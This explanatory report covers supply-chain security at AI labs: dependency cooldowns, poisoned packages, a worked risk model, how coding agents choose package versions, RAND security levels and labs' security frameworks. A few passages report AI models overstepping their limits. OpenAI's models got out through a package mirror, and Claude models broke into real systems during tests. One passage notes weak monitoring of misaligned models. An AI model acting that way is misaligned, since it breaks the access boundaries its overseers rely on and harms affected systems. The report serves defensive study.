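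A training cluster would be vulnerable to a similar mistake. Its machines are nearly identical and work on one job together, so an update that crashes some of them can halt the whole job. The lab would normally lose only the work since the last checkpoint, plus the time needed to revive the machines. It can reduce the risk by updating a few machines first, but this leaves the others unpatched for longer.

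### Broken systems, failed fixes and poisoned updates

Updates can do harm in three ways, and a lab needs different precautions against each.

When an update breaks a system, people usually notice within minutes. The lab can often return to the previous version, but this brings back the flaw the update was meant to fix. The main precautions are testing updates and installing them gradually, and both take time. OpenAI attributed a long ChatGPT outage in June 2025 to an operating-system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. OpenAI called the update routine, so the outage isn't evidence about emergency patching. Outsiders learned of it because ChatGPT stopped working for many users. They would probably never hear about a failed update that halted only a training run.

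A fix that leaves the flaw open is harder to spot because everything keeps working. NVIDIA's first repair of its Container Toolkit left the flaw open, though no frontier lab has confirmed being exposed to it. In a related case, OpenAI's models found another way to misuse its Artifactory mirror soon after the company had patched it. Testing whether the attack still works after the update can catch such problems, but makers under pressure to release a repair quickly have less time for that test, and so do their customers.

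Updates can also deliver malicious code. Of the three failures, this is the best documented at AI labs, since poisoned releases reached OpenAI twice and Mistral once in the spring of 2026. Testing for crashes and checking that an old flaw is gone can both miss such a release, because the program may still work normally. Haste helps attackers, as it did when Ultralytics users hurried to install a repaired version that was itself poisoned.

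## Does updating faster raise or lower the risk?

Faster updating does both, because it closes known flaws sooner but lets in more poisoned releases. Most people who have written about this accept that routine updates can wait a few days. They disagree about how much protection the wait gives and how to exempt urgent fixes.

### Who argues for what

According to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), William Woodruff made the best-known case for waiting to update in a November 2025 blog post. Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. The attackers had often prepared for weeks or months, but somebody usually discovered the poisoned release within a week of its publication. A seven-day waiting period, which developers often call a dependency cooldown, would have kept out eight of the ten. Woodruff called this an "80-90% reduction in exposure" from a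 free and easy technique.

Willison (2026) lists seven package managers, including npm and pip, that between September 2025 and February 2026 added or improved a setting to wait before installing new releases. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's service that proposes dependency updates to developers, has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, unless the developer chooses another period (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommends waiting seven days for npm packages.

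People who argue for patching at once mainly worry that attackers will study the fix. JFrog calls remediation speed the leading factor in security, and Britain's NCSC has urged organisations to patch within hours. JFrog was writing about its own product, which customers update directly from the company. Its argument is weaker for a package that one volunteer publishes on a public registry, because the update itself is more likely to be malicious.

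Others want to treat security fixes separately. The blog post *patch fast let it bake* recommends two queues, a fast one for flaws that attackers already use and a slow one for routine updates. GitHub's new default works roughly this way, since Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately. CISA's advice also fits this position. In April it recommended the seven-day wait for npm packages, and in June it gave federal agencies three days to fix the worst flaws.

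Exempting security fixes from a delay on updates requires knowing which releases contain them. Update tools generally identify these releases from published security advisories. If a project fixes a flaw without announcing it, as many do, the tool will delay the fix along with other updates. An attacker can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new code.

### How waiting would have done

The table applies a seven-day wait to the best-documented attacks.

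| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Found by | Would seven days have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | About five days | Unclear | Yes |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | A developer investigating slow logins | No |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Over 12 hours | Users | Yes |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | About two hours | "The community" | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | A user whose machine crashed | Yes |
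| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI's trusted reporters | Yes |
| Axios, March 2026 | About three hours | An automated scanner | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Under half an hour | An outside researcher | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes | An outside researcher | Yes |

In September 2025, the maintainer of the npm packages chalk and debug fell for a phishing message. Attackers poisoned those two packages and about a dozen others at the same time. Together, the packages have more than 2 billion downloads a week, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

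Waiting half a day before updating would have stopped every 2026 attack in the table. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* makes this point about Axios, though it calls 12 hours an aggressive minimum and notes that a week is the usual advice. The fake PyTorch dependency was on PyPI for about five days, so a developer with a three-day wait could still have installed it on the fourth. Extending the wait from three days to seven would have stopped one more attack in the table, but it would also have delayed each routine bug fix by four more days.

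Waiting to update works whenever somebody discovers the malicious code before the wait ends, however the attacker got it into the release. GitHub warns that waiting does little against a compromised build system, but that seems too pessimistic. The malicious TanStack releases and the first malicious Ultralytics releases came from compromised build systems, and people still discovered them within a day.

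Waiting until a release reaches a set age can also miss an attack that alters an old release. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP moved existing version tags to malicious code, which is why Christian Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* treats it as a different case from Axios and LiteLLM. A pipeline needs to pin dependencies to commit hashes, as well as wait, to protect against moved tags. Willison reports that PyPI has closed a similar gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old.

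All these records are biased because they include only attacks that somebody discovered. A backdoor that had sat unnoticed in a popular package for a year would not be among Woodruff's ten attacks or the 21 that GitHub reviewed. The true share of attacks that a week's wait would stop is therefore probably lower than 80% to 90%.

### If everybody waited

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting works only because other people install the release first and get hacked. If everybody waited, nobody would be left to notice the attack. Woodruff replied on the forum Lobsters that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which are paid to find malware quickly. Woodruff said that scanning had caught the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, and that finding them in time didn't require victims.

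For LiteLLM in March, the public record fits Paterson's view better. In the best-documented discovery, Callum McMahon investigated because a programming mistake in the malware had crashed their machine. Without that mistake, discovery might have taken longer. PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload and 13 reports in all, which it attributes to "concerned users". A scanning company may have found the malware independently, but PyPI's account doesn't mention one.

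The other 2026 cases support Woodruff. A scanner flagged the Axios attack within about six minutes, according to *patch fast let it bake*, although Datadog says it was discovered after about three hours. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, reports from PyPI's trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. Outside researchers, not victims, were the first known to spot the TanStack releases and the October version of LiteLLM.

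Scanners and researchers would probably still catch most malicious updates if everybody waited to install them, though perhaps not as fast. The ones they miss are a bigger problem. If nobody had installed the backdoored version of xz early, it might have reached the stable editions of Linux undiscovered.

Many people will go on installing new releases immediately. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories (9%) had set Dependabot to wait before proposing new releases by the end of April 2026. Nearly two thirds of the general delays were seven days. GitHub's three-day default has since raised the number of projects that wait, but it covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer who types an install command still gets the newest release unless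 the package manager has its own waiting rule.

The insanitybit blog post *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) raises a different objection, that past results came from a time when attackers expected their targets to update quickly. If waiting becomes normal, attackers can adapt, for example by making their code inactive at first. That is a fair criticism of Woodruff's estimate. But dormant code is still public, so a scanner has a week to find it before the attacker gains anything. The xz attacker hid code for longer, after more than two years of preparation, but few criminals looking for cloud keys would put in that much work.

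Paterson would rather have registries impose the delay themselves, by holding each new release in a queue before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release there, and the registry could notify the project's maintainers. Such a notice could have alerted LiteLLM's team in March to a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better but thought developers would be reluctant to give up instant publication. Queues would also need a faster route for security fixes, so they wouldn't remove the main difficulty.

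### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab's software has 1,000 new releases over some period. One is poisoned, and 20 fix flaws that an attacker could exploit. Waiting a week gives others time to catch 90% of poisoned releases. A compromise does the same harm whether it comes from a poisoned release or an old flaw.

If the lab installs everything at once, it installs the one poisoned release and delays no fixes. It can expect 1 compromise.

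If the lab waits a week before installing any update, the poisoned release still gets through 10% of the time, which adds 0.1 expected compromises. The lab also leaves 20 flaws open for a week each. If each flaw has a 1% chance of being exploited in that week, they add 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 expected compromises, for a total of 0.3. If the chance is 10%, they add 2, for a total of 2.1.

Waiting is as risky as installing updates immediately when 0.1 + 20p = 1, where p is the chance that attackers exploit a given flaw during the delay. This gives p = 4.5%. If the lab's only choices are to wait or to install everything immediately, it should wait when p is below 4.5% and install when p is above it.

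It can also let the 20 fixes through immediately and hold back the other 980 releases. If the poisoned release is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, there is a 2% chance that it is one of the fixes, which skip the wait, and that adds 0.02. There is a 98% chance that it is one of the others, where one poisoned release in ten gets past the wait, and that adds 0.098. The total is about 0.12.

| Rule | Expected compromises if p is 1% | Expected compromises if p is 10% |
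|---|---|---|
| Install everything at once | 1 | 1 |
| Wait a week for everything | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Wait a week, except for the 20 fixes | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On these numbers, separate treatment is better than installing everything at once, whatever the value of p. It is also better than making everything wait, unless p is below about 0.09%, which means that fewer than one in a thousand delayed fixes is exploited.

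### The weakest assumptions

The least certain number is p, and it can differ greatly between machines in the same lab. Attackers tried to use the PHP flaws on the day the fix came out, while the Ray flaw didn't appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws for months. One commenter on Brockmeier's article wrote that a week's delay is an acceptable risk for many people because attackers can't try every site at once, but that they are likely to try high-value targets among the first. A frontier lab is such a target. Its inference servers may well be above the 4.5% line, while a library inside a closed training cluster is probably far below it, so a single rule for the whole lab would be wrong for one of them.

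The assumption that attackers poison fixes and routine updates equally often may also be wrong. Once a lab exempts fixes from the wait, an attacker has a reason to make a poisoned release look like one, and insanitybit points out that attackers could get a security notice issued to do this. If a poisoned release had a 50% chance of passing as a fix, the expected number of compromises under separate treatment would rise from 0.12 to 0.55. That is still better than installing everything immediately, but making everything wait would then be safer whenever p was below 2.25%.

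The break-even assumes, for convenience, that a poisoned package and an old flaw do equal harm, but there is little evidence for this. A poisoned package starts inside the lab, while an attacker using an old flaw may get only as far as one web server. If a poisoned package did three times as much harm, the break-even would rise to 13.5%. But OpenAI's experience suggests that an old flaw could do more harm, since the researchers who used a year-old flaw in its forum got into an employee's account and the company's internal GitHub.

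The estimate of one poisoned release in 1,000 is almost certainly too high. Cesarano and Monperrus counted about 11,500 dependencies in their open-source AI stack. If each had one new release a month, a lab running that stack would face 138 poisoned releases a year. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) counts one or two newsworthy cases of malware in dependencies a month, and although one case can involve dozens of packages, no single lab uses all of them. With one poisoned release in 10,000 and the same number of fixes, the break-even would fall to 0.45%, which favours quick updates. But the estimate of 20 exploitable flaws per 1,000 releases may also be too high. If both estimates are ten times too high, the break-even stays at 4.5%, because it depends only on their ratio.

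The example also assumes that a lab that updates immediately always installs the poisoned release. If the release is public for three hours and the lab updates once a day at a fixed time, the lab has only a one-in-eight chance of installing it. But at a large lab, build pipelines and hundreds of engineers install packages all day, so at least one of them would probably install the release during those three hours.

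### How coding agents choose packages

AI coding agents now choose many dependencies themselves. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks and checked which package versions they declared. Each task described a feature without mentioning packages, and each agent attempted it three times. Among runs that used the expected package, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent declared an outdated version in 29% (42 of 146) and the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent in 39% (54 of 139).

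The result depended on how the agent got the version number. When it wrote the number from memory, it tended to choose a version from its training data, which could be months or years old. When it used an install command, it usually got the newest release. Neither agent declared an outdated version in any of the npm or PyPI runs. Writing the number from memory therefore protects an agent well against a newly released poisoned version but exposes it to old flaws, while using an install command does the reverse.

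The agents did worst with ready-made steps for GitHub's build pipelines. Both used an outdated version in all 30 runs, and they named it with a floating tag. This combines the two risks, because the code is old but can still change. Using a floating tag was also one of the two mistakes that OpenAI found behind its Axios incident.

YUL, the tool Sharma and colleagues built, compares each version an agent declares with the newest in the registry. If the agent's version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and supplies the current version number. This corrected 93% of the outdated choices by Opus and 96% of those by DeepSeek. But YUL enforces the newest release even if it has just come out, so in the first hours of an attack it could move an agent from a safe version to a poisoned one. A lab could avoid this by having YUL enforce the newest release at least a week old, with an exception for security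 fixes.

Agents also sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of those names and wait for somebody to install the package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same set of nearly 40,000 programming prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. In an earlier study of 2024 models, the average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open models have improved much more. Stronger models released since Churilov's tests in April may do better.

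All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker could register one name and reach users of several AI companies. Attackers don't seem to do this often. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and not all of those packages were harmful. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and someone registered another and used it to host malware after the tests.

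A waiting period blocks a package registered yesterday but not one that an attacker registered last year. YUL would also accept the older package, because it exists. A stronger defence is a package mirror that refuses any package the lab hasn't already approved. Approval takes time, but new packages may be rare enough for this to work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of the changes that agents proposed added a new dependency. The share may have risen since then, because today's agents take on larger jobs than the ones in the study.

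An older comparison, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (January 2026), found that 2.5% of the versions agents chose had known flaws, compared with 1.6% of those people chose. The agents' mistakes were also harder to repair. Developers had to move to a new major version, which can break existing code, to fix 37% of the agents' flawed choices and 13% of the people's.

### Fixes written and installed by machines

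Early AI-written fixes were often poor. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models often removed a symptom but left the cause, and a 2024 study in which repeated attempts cycled through versions of the same mistake.

Those results are now out of date. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of language models' abilities in security research, rates the best AI-written fixes as expert-level. Its main evidence is OpenAI's Defense Factory, a production system for selected partners, where people later rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes. The survey rates publicly available models one grade lower.

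The rollback rate probably understates the number of bad fixes. Some fixes break nothing but leave the flaw partly open, as NVIDIA's first Container Toolkit repair did, and people have no reason to roll those back. A better measure would be how often an attack still works after the fix.

Good AI-written fixes would still make the choice between waiting and updating easier. A lab could repair its own copy of a package as soon as it learned of a flaw, without waiting for the maintainers or installing a new release written by strangers. It would then have to maintain that repair until the official fix arrived.

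Installing updates automatically saves time but removes a person who might have noticed something odd. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 56% of Dependabot schedules checked for updates daily and outside automation approved about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. Those figures predate the widespread use of coding agents, and GitHub's default wait has since changed the timing. Losing the human reviewer may matter less than it seems, because people who approve a dependency update rarely read all the new code. Automatic approval is reasonable for a release that has completed its wait and passed the lab's tests, but a release that is an hour old needs some other check.

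AI could do some of that checking. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues for inspecting each release for unusual behaviour and holding back only the suspicious ones, though Sonatype sells a service that does this. There is some independent evidence that AI can help, since McMahon used Claude to confirm that the LiteLLM release was malicious. But McMahon already suspected that package, and confirming a suspicion is much easier than finding one bad release among thousands.

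Before replacing the waiting period with AI review, a lab would need to know how many poisoned releases the reviewer misses. Attackers can run commercial scanners on their own code before publishing it, so a reviewer that does well on past attacks may do worse on new ones. A safer first step is to use both, and shorten the wait only if the reviewer keeps finding attacks before anyone else reports them.

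### Being fast and careful at once

A lab can have someone review each fix before it skips the wait. The reviewer should confirm that the flaw affects the lab, that the notice comes from a source other than the release itself, and that the changed code does what the notice describes. Suppose this review holds each fix for a day and stops 80% of poisoned releases that pose as fixes. In the example where the poisoned release has a 50% chance of passing as a fix, the expected number of compromises from poisoned releases would fall from 0.55 to 0.15. The review would be worthwhile as long as the chance of attackers using a given flaw during that day was below 2%. That chance is probably below 2% for a library in a closed cluster. For the flaws in PHP or in JFrog's Artifactory mirror, a lab would be wiser to review the fix within an hour or two, or to disconnect the system during the review.

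In a phased rollout, a lab installs an update on a few machines before the rest. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes this as a fairer alternative to waiting. It is a good way to catch an update that crashes machines, but it is less useful against credential theft, because an attacker may need to reach only one machine with the right key on it. The first machines should therefore hold fake credentials and have no route to anything valuable. A lab that published what it found on them would also do some of the early testing that Paterson accuses others of avoiding.

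Using fewer dependencies reduces both risks. If a lab halved the number of releases in the example, it would also halve the poisoned releases, the fixes, and every total in the table. But the risks fall only if the lab removes the code. One reader of Brockmeier's article objected that replacing many small packages with one large one can leave just as much unchecked code and make it harder to see. Copying the code into the lab's own programs doesn't remove it either.

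Sometimes a lab can add only the lines that repair the flaw to the version it already uses, as Linux distributions often do for their stable editions. This keeps out everything else in the new release, including any malicious code, and leaves few enough changed lines for a person to review carefully. The method works poorly when the repair depends on other recent changes, and it requires someone who understands the package. AI models may now be good enough to do much of that work, which would make the method practical for more packages.

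Isolating a system until it is patched lowers p, the chance of exploitation. If isolation cut p from 10% to 1%, waiting a week to install every update would lead to 0.3 expected compromises in the example instead of 2.1. Isolation also limits what a poisoned package can do, which is why the blog insanitybit prefers it to waiting. The blog recommends installing packages in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a package away from other files and the network, and separating programs that hold secrets from those that can reach the internet.

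Waiting and isolation both need settings that take effect on every machine. Tanaka and colleagues found one repository whose owner had written "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days", so the rule looked active but delayed nothing. Andrew Nesbitt's survey *package managers need to cool down* (March 2026) lists at least ten names for the same setting across different tools. A lab can check its own rule by trying to install a harmless package that it published that morning, which should fail if the waiting period is working.

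## What do labs' security frameworks and the law require?

Labs choose for themselves whether to use waiting periods, isolation and fast patching. Most frontier labs have also published a framework that describes the dangers they watch for in their models and the protections they intend to have. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the subject. Few of these frameworks and laws specify how soon a lab must install a fix or how it should check a new package. They give more detail about which attackers a lab should be able to stop, and several labs base that part of their framework on the same report.

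### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It describes each level by the strongest attacker that level should be able to stop. The figures below are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
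| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly states | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND treats attacks through suppliers as a separate category. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists attacks through services and equipment the organisation uses, code it builds into its own, and vendors with access to its information. There was an example of each in 2026. OpenAI's models got out through a package mirror the company used, the Axios and TanStack attacks came in through installed code, and Mercor was a vendor to several labs.

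The levels describe how well a lab protects its weights, so a break-in elsewhere at the lab doesn't show which level it has reached. TeamPCP is the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop, and malware attributed to it ran on two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI could still have met SL3 if those computers gave no route to its weights, which requires keeping weights off laptops. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' laptops at AI labs sometimes still hold weights, but expected labs to reduce this. A poisoned package on such a laptop would already be past most of the barriers protecting the weights.

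Ranking attackers by budget also works poorly for poisoned packages. The table ranks attackers by what they would spend on one target, but the people who poisoned TanStack spread their costs over every organisation that installed it. A group that would never have spent $1 million on breaking into OpenAI still got code onto its machines. A lab that plans for SL3 should probably assume that much weaker attackers will sometimes start inside its office network.

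RAND's levels also don't cover everything a lab has to protect. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set of five levels for algorithmic insights, with 44 ways to attack them. There is less guidance on sabotage. A lab could make its weights very hard to copy and still load a poisoned training library. Sabotage is getting some attention. The agenda of a July workshop on data centre security held by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included a RAND talk called "Integrity First". In security, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or software.

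### Work on the highest level

Most of the later work has gone into SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first version of a standard, was published in May. It defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. Thiergart works on the SL5 Task Force, a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and data centre operators. The task force treats supply chain security as one of four parts of the problem, alongside cyber, physical and insider security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

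RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that SL5 data centers for running finished models could be built now with proven technology. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. It also uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. A lab could bring in a software update through an inward-pointing diode, and malicious code in the update could not send data back through it. However, answers to users would need another path out, and the malicious code could still sabotage the system from inside.

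RAND recommends these buildings for national security and emergency response. Research clusters are harder to isolate because researchers constantly want new packages and need to move data. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to put inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future". It had not given the same attention to the physical security that such a site would need. The May and October positions are compatible if inference is much easier to isolate than research, which seems likely.

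Standards for the lower levels may matter more over the next few years, because labs could meet them sooner. RAND presented an SL3 standard at the NIST workshop. NIST published draft guidance on AI data centre security and took comments until 25 September. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expected that the guidance might become part of federal purchasing rules and ordinary commercial practice. If it did, a lab that wanted government contracts would have a reason to follow it even if no law required it.

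### What Anthropic planned, built and now recommends

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for its next security standard, ASL-3, which it labelled non-binding. The plans are still on the policy page of Anthropic (2026). The company would use automated scanning to keep an inventory of all the software it used. It would scan every incoming package so that staff could download only secure ones, and it would require packages to carry provenance metadata. Employees' devices that fell behind on critical updates would lose access until someone patched them. Outside testers would simulate a software supply chain attack.

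The May 2025 report on ASL-3 describes what Anthropic had done by then. The company's current policy, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as in force on 2 December.

| | Plans, October 2024 | ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Scan every incoming package; allow only secure ones | Dependency scanning and package verification | Central controls on outside applications and software updates |
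| Deadline for patches | "Quickly" | None given | None given |
| Provenance checks | Required for packages | Signature checks in its own build pipeline | Not mentioned |
| Sabotage | Not a separate aim | Focus is on theft of weights | Covers modified models as well as stolen ones |
| Attackers left out | Not discussed in the plans | States that target Anthropic specifically; sophisticated insiders; about ten other groups | Those bound by a credible shared safety regime |
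| Outside checks | Hired attackers test the defences | Audits, certifications, hired attackers | Yearly review of procedure; outside review of some risk reports |
| Status | Non-binding plan | Reported as done | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |

Only the middle column reports controls that Anthropic had in place, and even there it is hard to tell how much of the plan was carried out. "Dependency scanning" could mean that a new package must pass a scan before anyone can install it, or that a program checks installed packages every night and sends a list to the security team. The first might have blocked a poisoned version of Axios before it was installed, while the second would have reported it the next morning. The same report says Anthropic was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Such exceptions are normal at any large company, and the report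 is more candid about them than most security documents, but they mean that a control can exist without covering every machine.

Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so the shorter treatment of dependencies in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean weaker security. Anthropic also applies the recommendation on software updates to models as capable as the ones it already sells, and expects to keep meeting it. The recommendation covers updates as a possible route for thieves, but not the danger of failing to install them.

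### Which attackers ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. In May 2025 the company also widened an exclusion for insiders, from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders. Its definition of a sophisticated insider includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

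Whether the standard covers a poisoned package depends more on the method of attack than on who sent it. Google attributed the Axios attack to a North Korean group, but the package went to anyone who installed it, so the attack would be in scope. A long-running operation like the xz backdoor would probably be out of scope if a state was behind it, because the standard covers states only when they don't use novel methods. The standard also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-like resources that can build new attacks from zero-days.

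The number of groups that can obtain a zero-day is probably now well above that estimate of ten, and it will grow as open models catch up. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in a widely used package mirror while working on something else. Those models ran without the safeguards of public ones, so it doesn't follow that every criminal can do the same.

Anthropic said it left these attackers out because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning is sensible for deciding how much protection a model needs against misuse, but it is less convincing for a state that wants the weights so it can catch up in AI, or for one that wants to damage a competitor's training run.

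### A threshold met and a level not promised

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) said the change drew on more than two years' experience with the policy. In the policy, Anthropic explains that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

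One of the policy's industry recommendations is that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, its developer should be able to argue strongly that even teams backed by top states could not do catastrophic harm by stealing the AI's weights. This would likely require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The recommendation also covers protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and against unauthorised modification of models.

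*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to a document published the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the one to regulators is about where the research is heading and the other is about a single model.

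Anthropic has concluded that its work has reached, or is about to reach, the point where a developer should have something like SL4, but it has not promised to have it. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, complete records of AI development, better internal testing and published risk reports. A reasonable defence is that SL4 may not be achievable in time, given how fast AI is progressing, and that a goal the company might reach is worth more than a promise it knows it would break. Still, the policy's mention of SL4 does not mean that Anthropic's clusters have it.

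Anthropic's dated goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The main security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect both weights and training. A second, due on 1 January 2027, is to collect central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for intruders and suspicious insiders. Anthropic calls such goals public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. It has already postponed the first phase of its research on isolated environments from May to September so that staff could work on the broader list.

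One control in the Roadmap has moved from a goal to a prototype, which Anthropic reported in October. It runs on the company's live inference servers and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic started signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures exposed one rare, harmless fault. Catching a real fault is better evidence than a statement that a control exists. The check is meant to detect tampering with the servers that leaves the weights unchanged. It can't show that the weights were sound to begin with, so a model sabotaged during training would pass.

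### OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. In the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. The development requirement matters for dependencies because training clusters and research machines handle a model long before any customer uses it. The framework's appendix includes supply chain security and independent audits among its security controls.

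*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of that version, objected that it didn't specify what a Critical model would require. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework.

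*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, covers twelve companies and lists protection of model weights as one of the elements their policies share. The policies describe this protection in very different terms, as a few of the 2025 versions show.

| Framework | Security aim |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its own High and Critical standards |
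| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models |
| xAI, August 2025 | Stop a motivated attacker who isn't a state |
| Meta, February 2025 | Restrict access and prevent hacking, with no attacker named |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use RAND's scale. Google DeepMind reserves SL4 for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for such AI and for AI that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons. xAI's aim excludes attacks by states, whatever their method, so it would not cover the Axios attack if Google's attribution is right. Meta limited its promise for the most dangerous models to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. This limit could excuse a great deal, although the other companies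 presumably apply a similar one without writing it down.

None of these frameworks gives a number of days for installing a security fix. This is partly defensible, since no single deadline suits every machine in a lab. But the US government's rule for its own agencies sets several deadlines, depending on the danger, and a lab could publish similar deadlines without revealing what software it runs.

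### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic's 2025 report mentions outside audits of the first design of its ASL-3 controls, which led to improvements. It also lists certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. An auditor for SOC 2 Type 2 checks that controls worked over a period of months, not just on paper. But these certification audits cover general business security, so a company can pass one and still have a floating tag in its build pipeline.

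The current policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures, a review limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The other kind covers the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the nearly complete text. Anthropic's oversight trust can also ask for a review at any time.

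It is unclear whether the November announcement triggers the first of those conditions, because the rule is about models and Anthropic says its newest released model hasn't crossed the threshold. For software security, the choice of reviewers is a bigger limitation. The policy asks for experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, who can judge an argument about a model's behaviour but may have no particular skill at examining a package mirror.

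METR's October 2026 review covered only the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers would not have learned this from the company's own version. The risk report does discuss weight security, but in an appendix about stopping models from misbehaving, which is a different question from whether outsiders could get in through a dependency.

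Incidents have prompted another review. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called this partly "a failure of operational security" and said the company would ask METR for an independent review. Because a supplier's mistake removed a boundary that Anthropic relied on, this review could be more relevant to dependencies than the others if it examines how the company checks its suppliers.

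An outside reviewer could learn a good deal about a lab's patching from a table of the past year's most serious flaws in software the lab runs, with the day each fix came out and the day it reached the last affected machine. The reviewer could publish the median and longest delays without naming the programs.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" weights include those of a model that the public can use but not download. Because the requirement covers modification, it applies at least to sabotage that changes the weights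 themselves.

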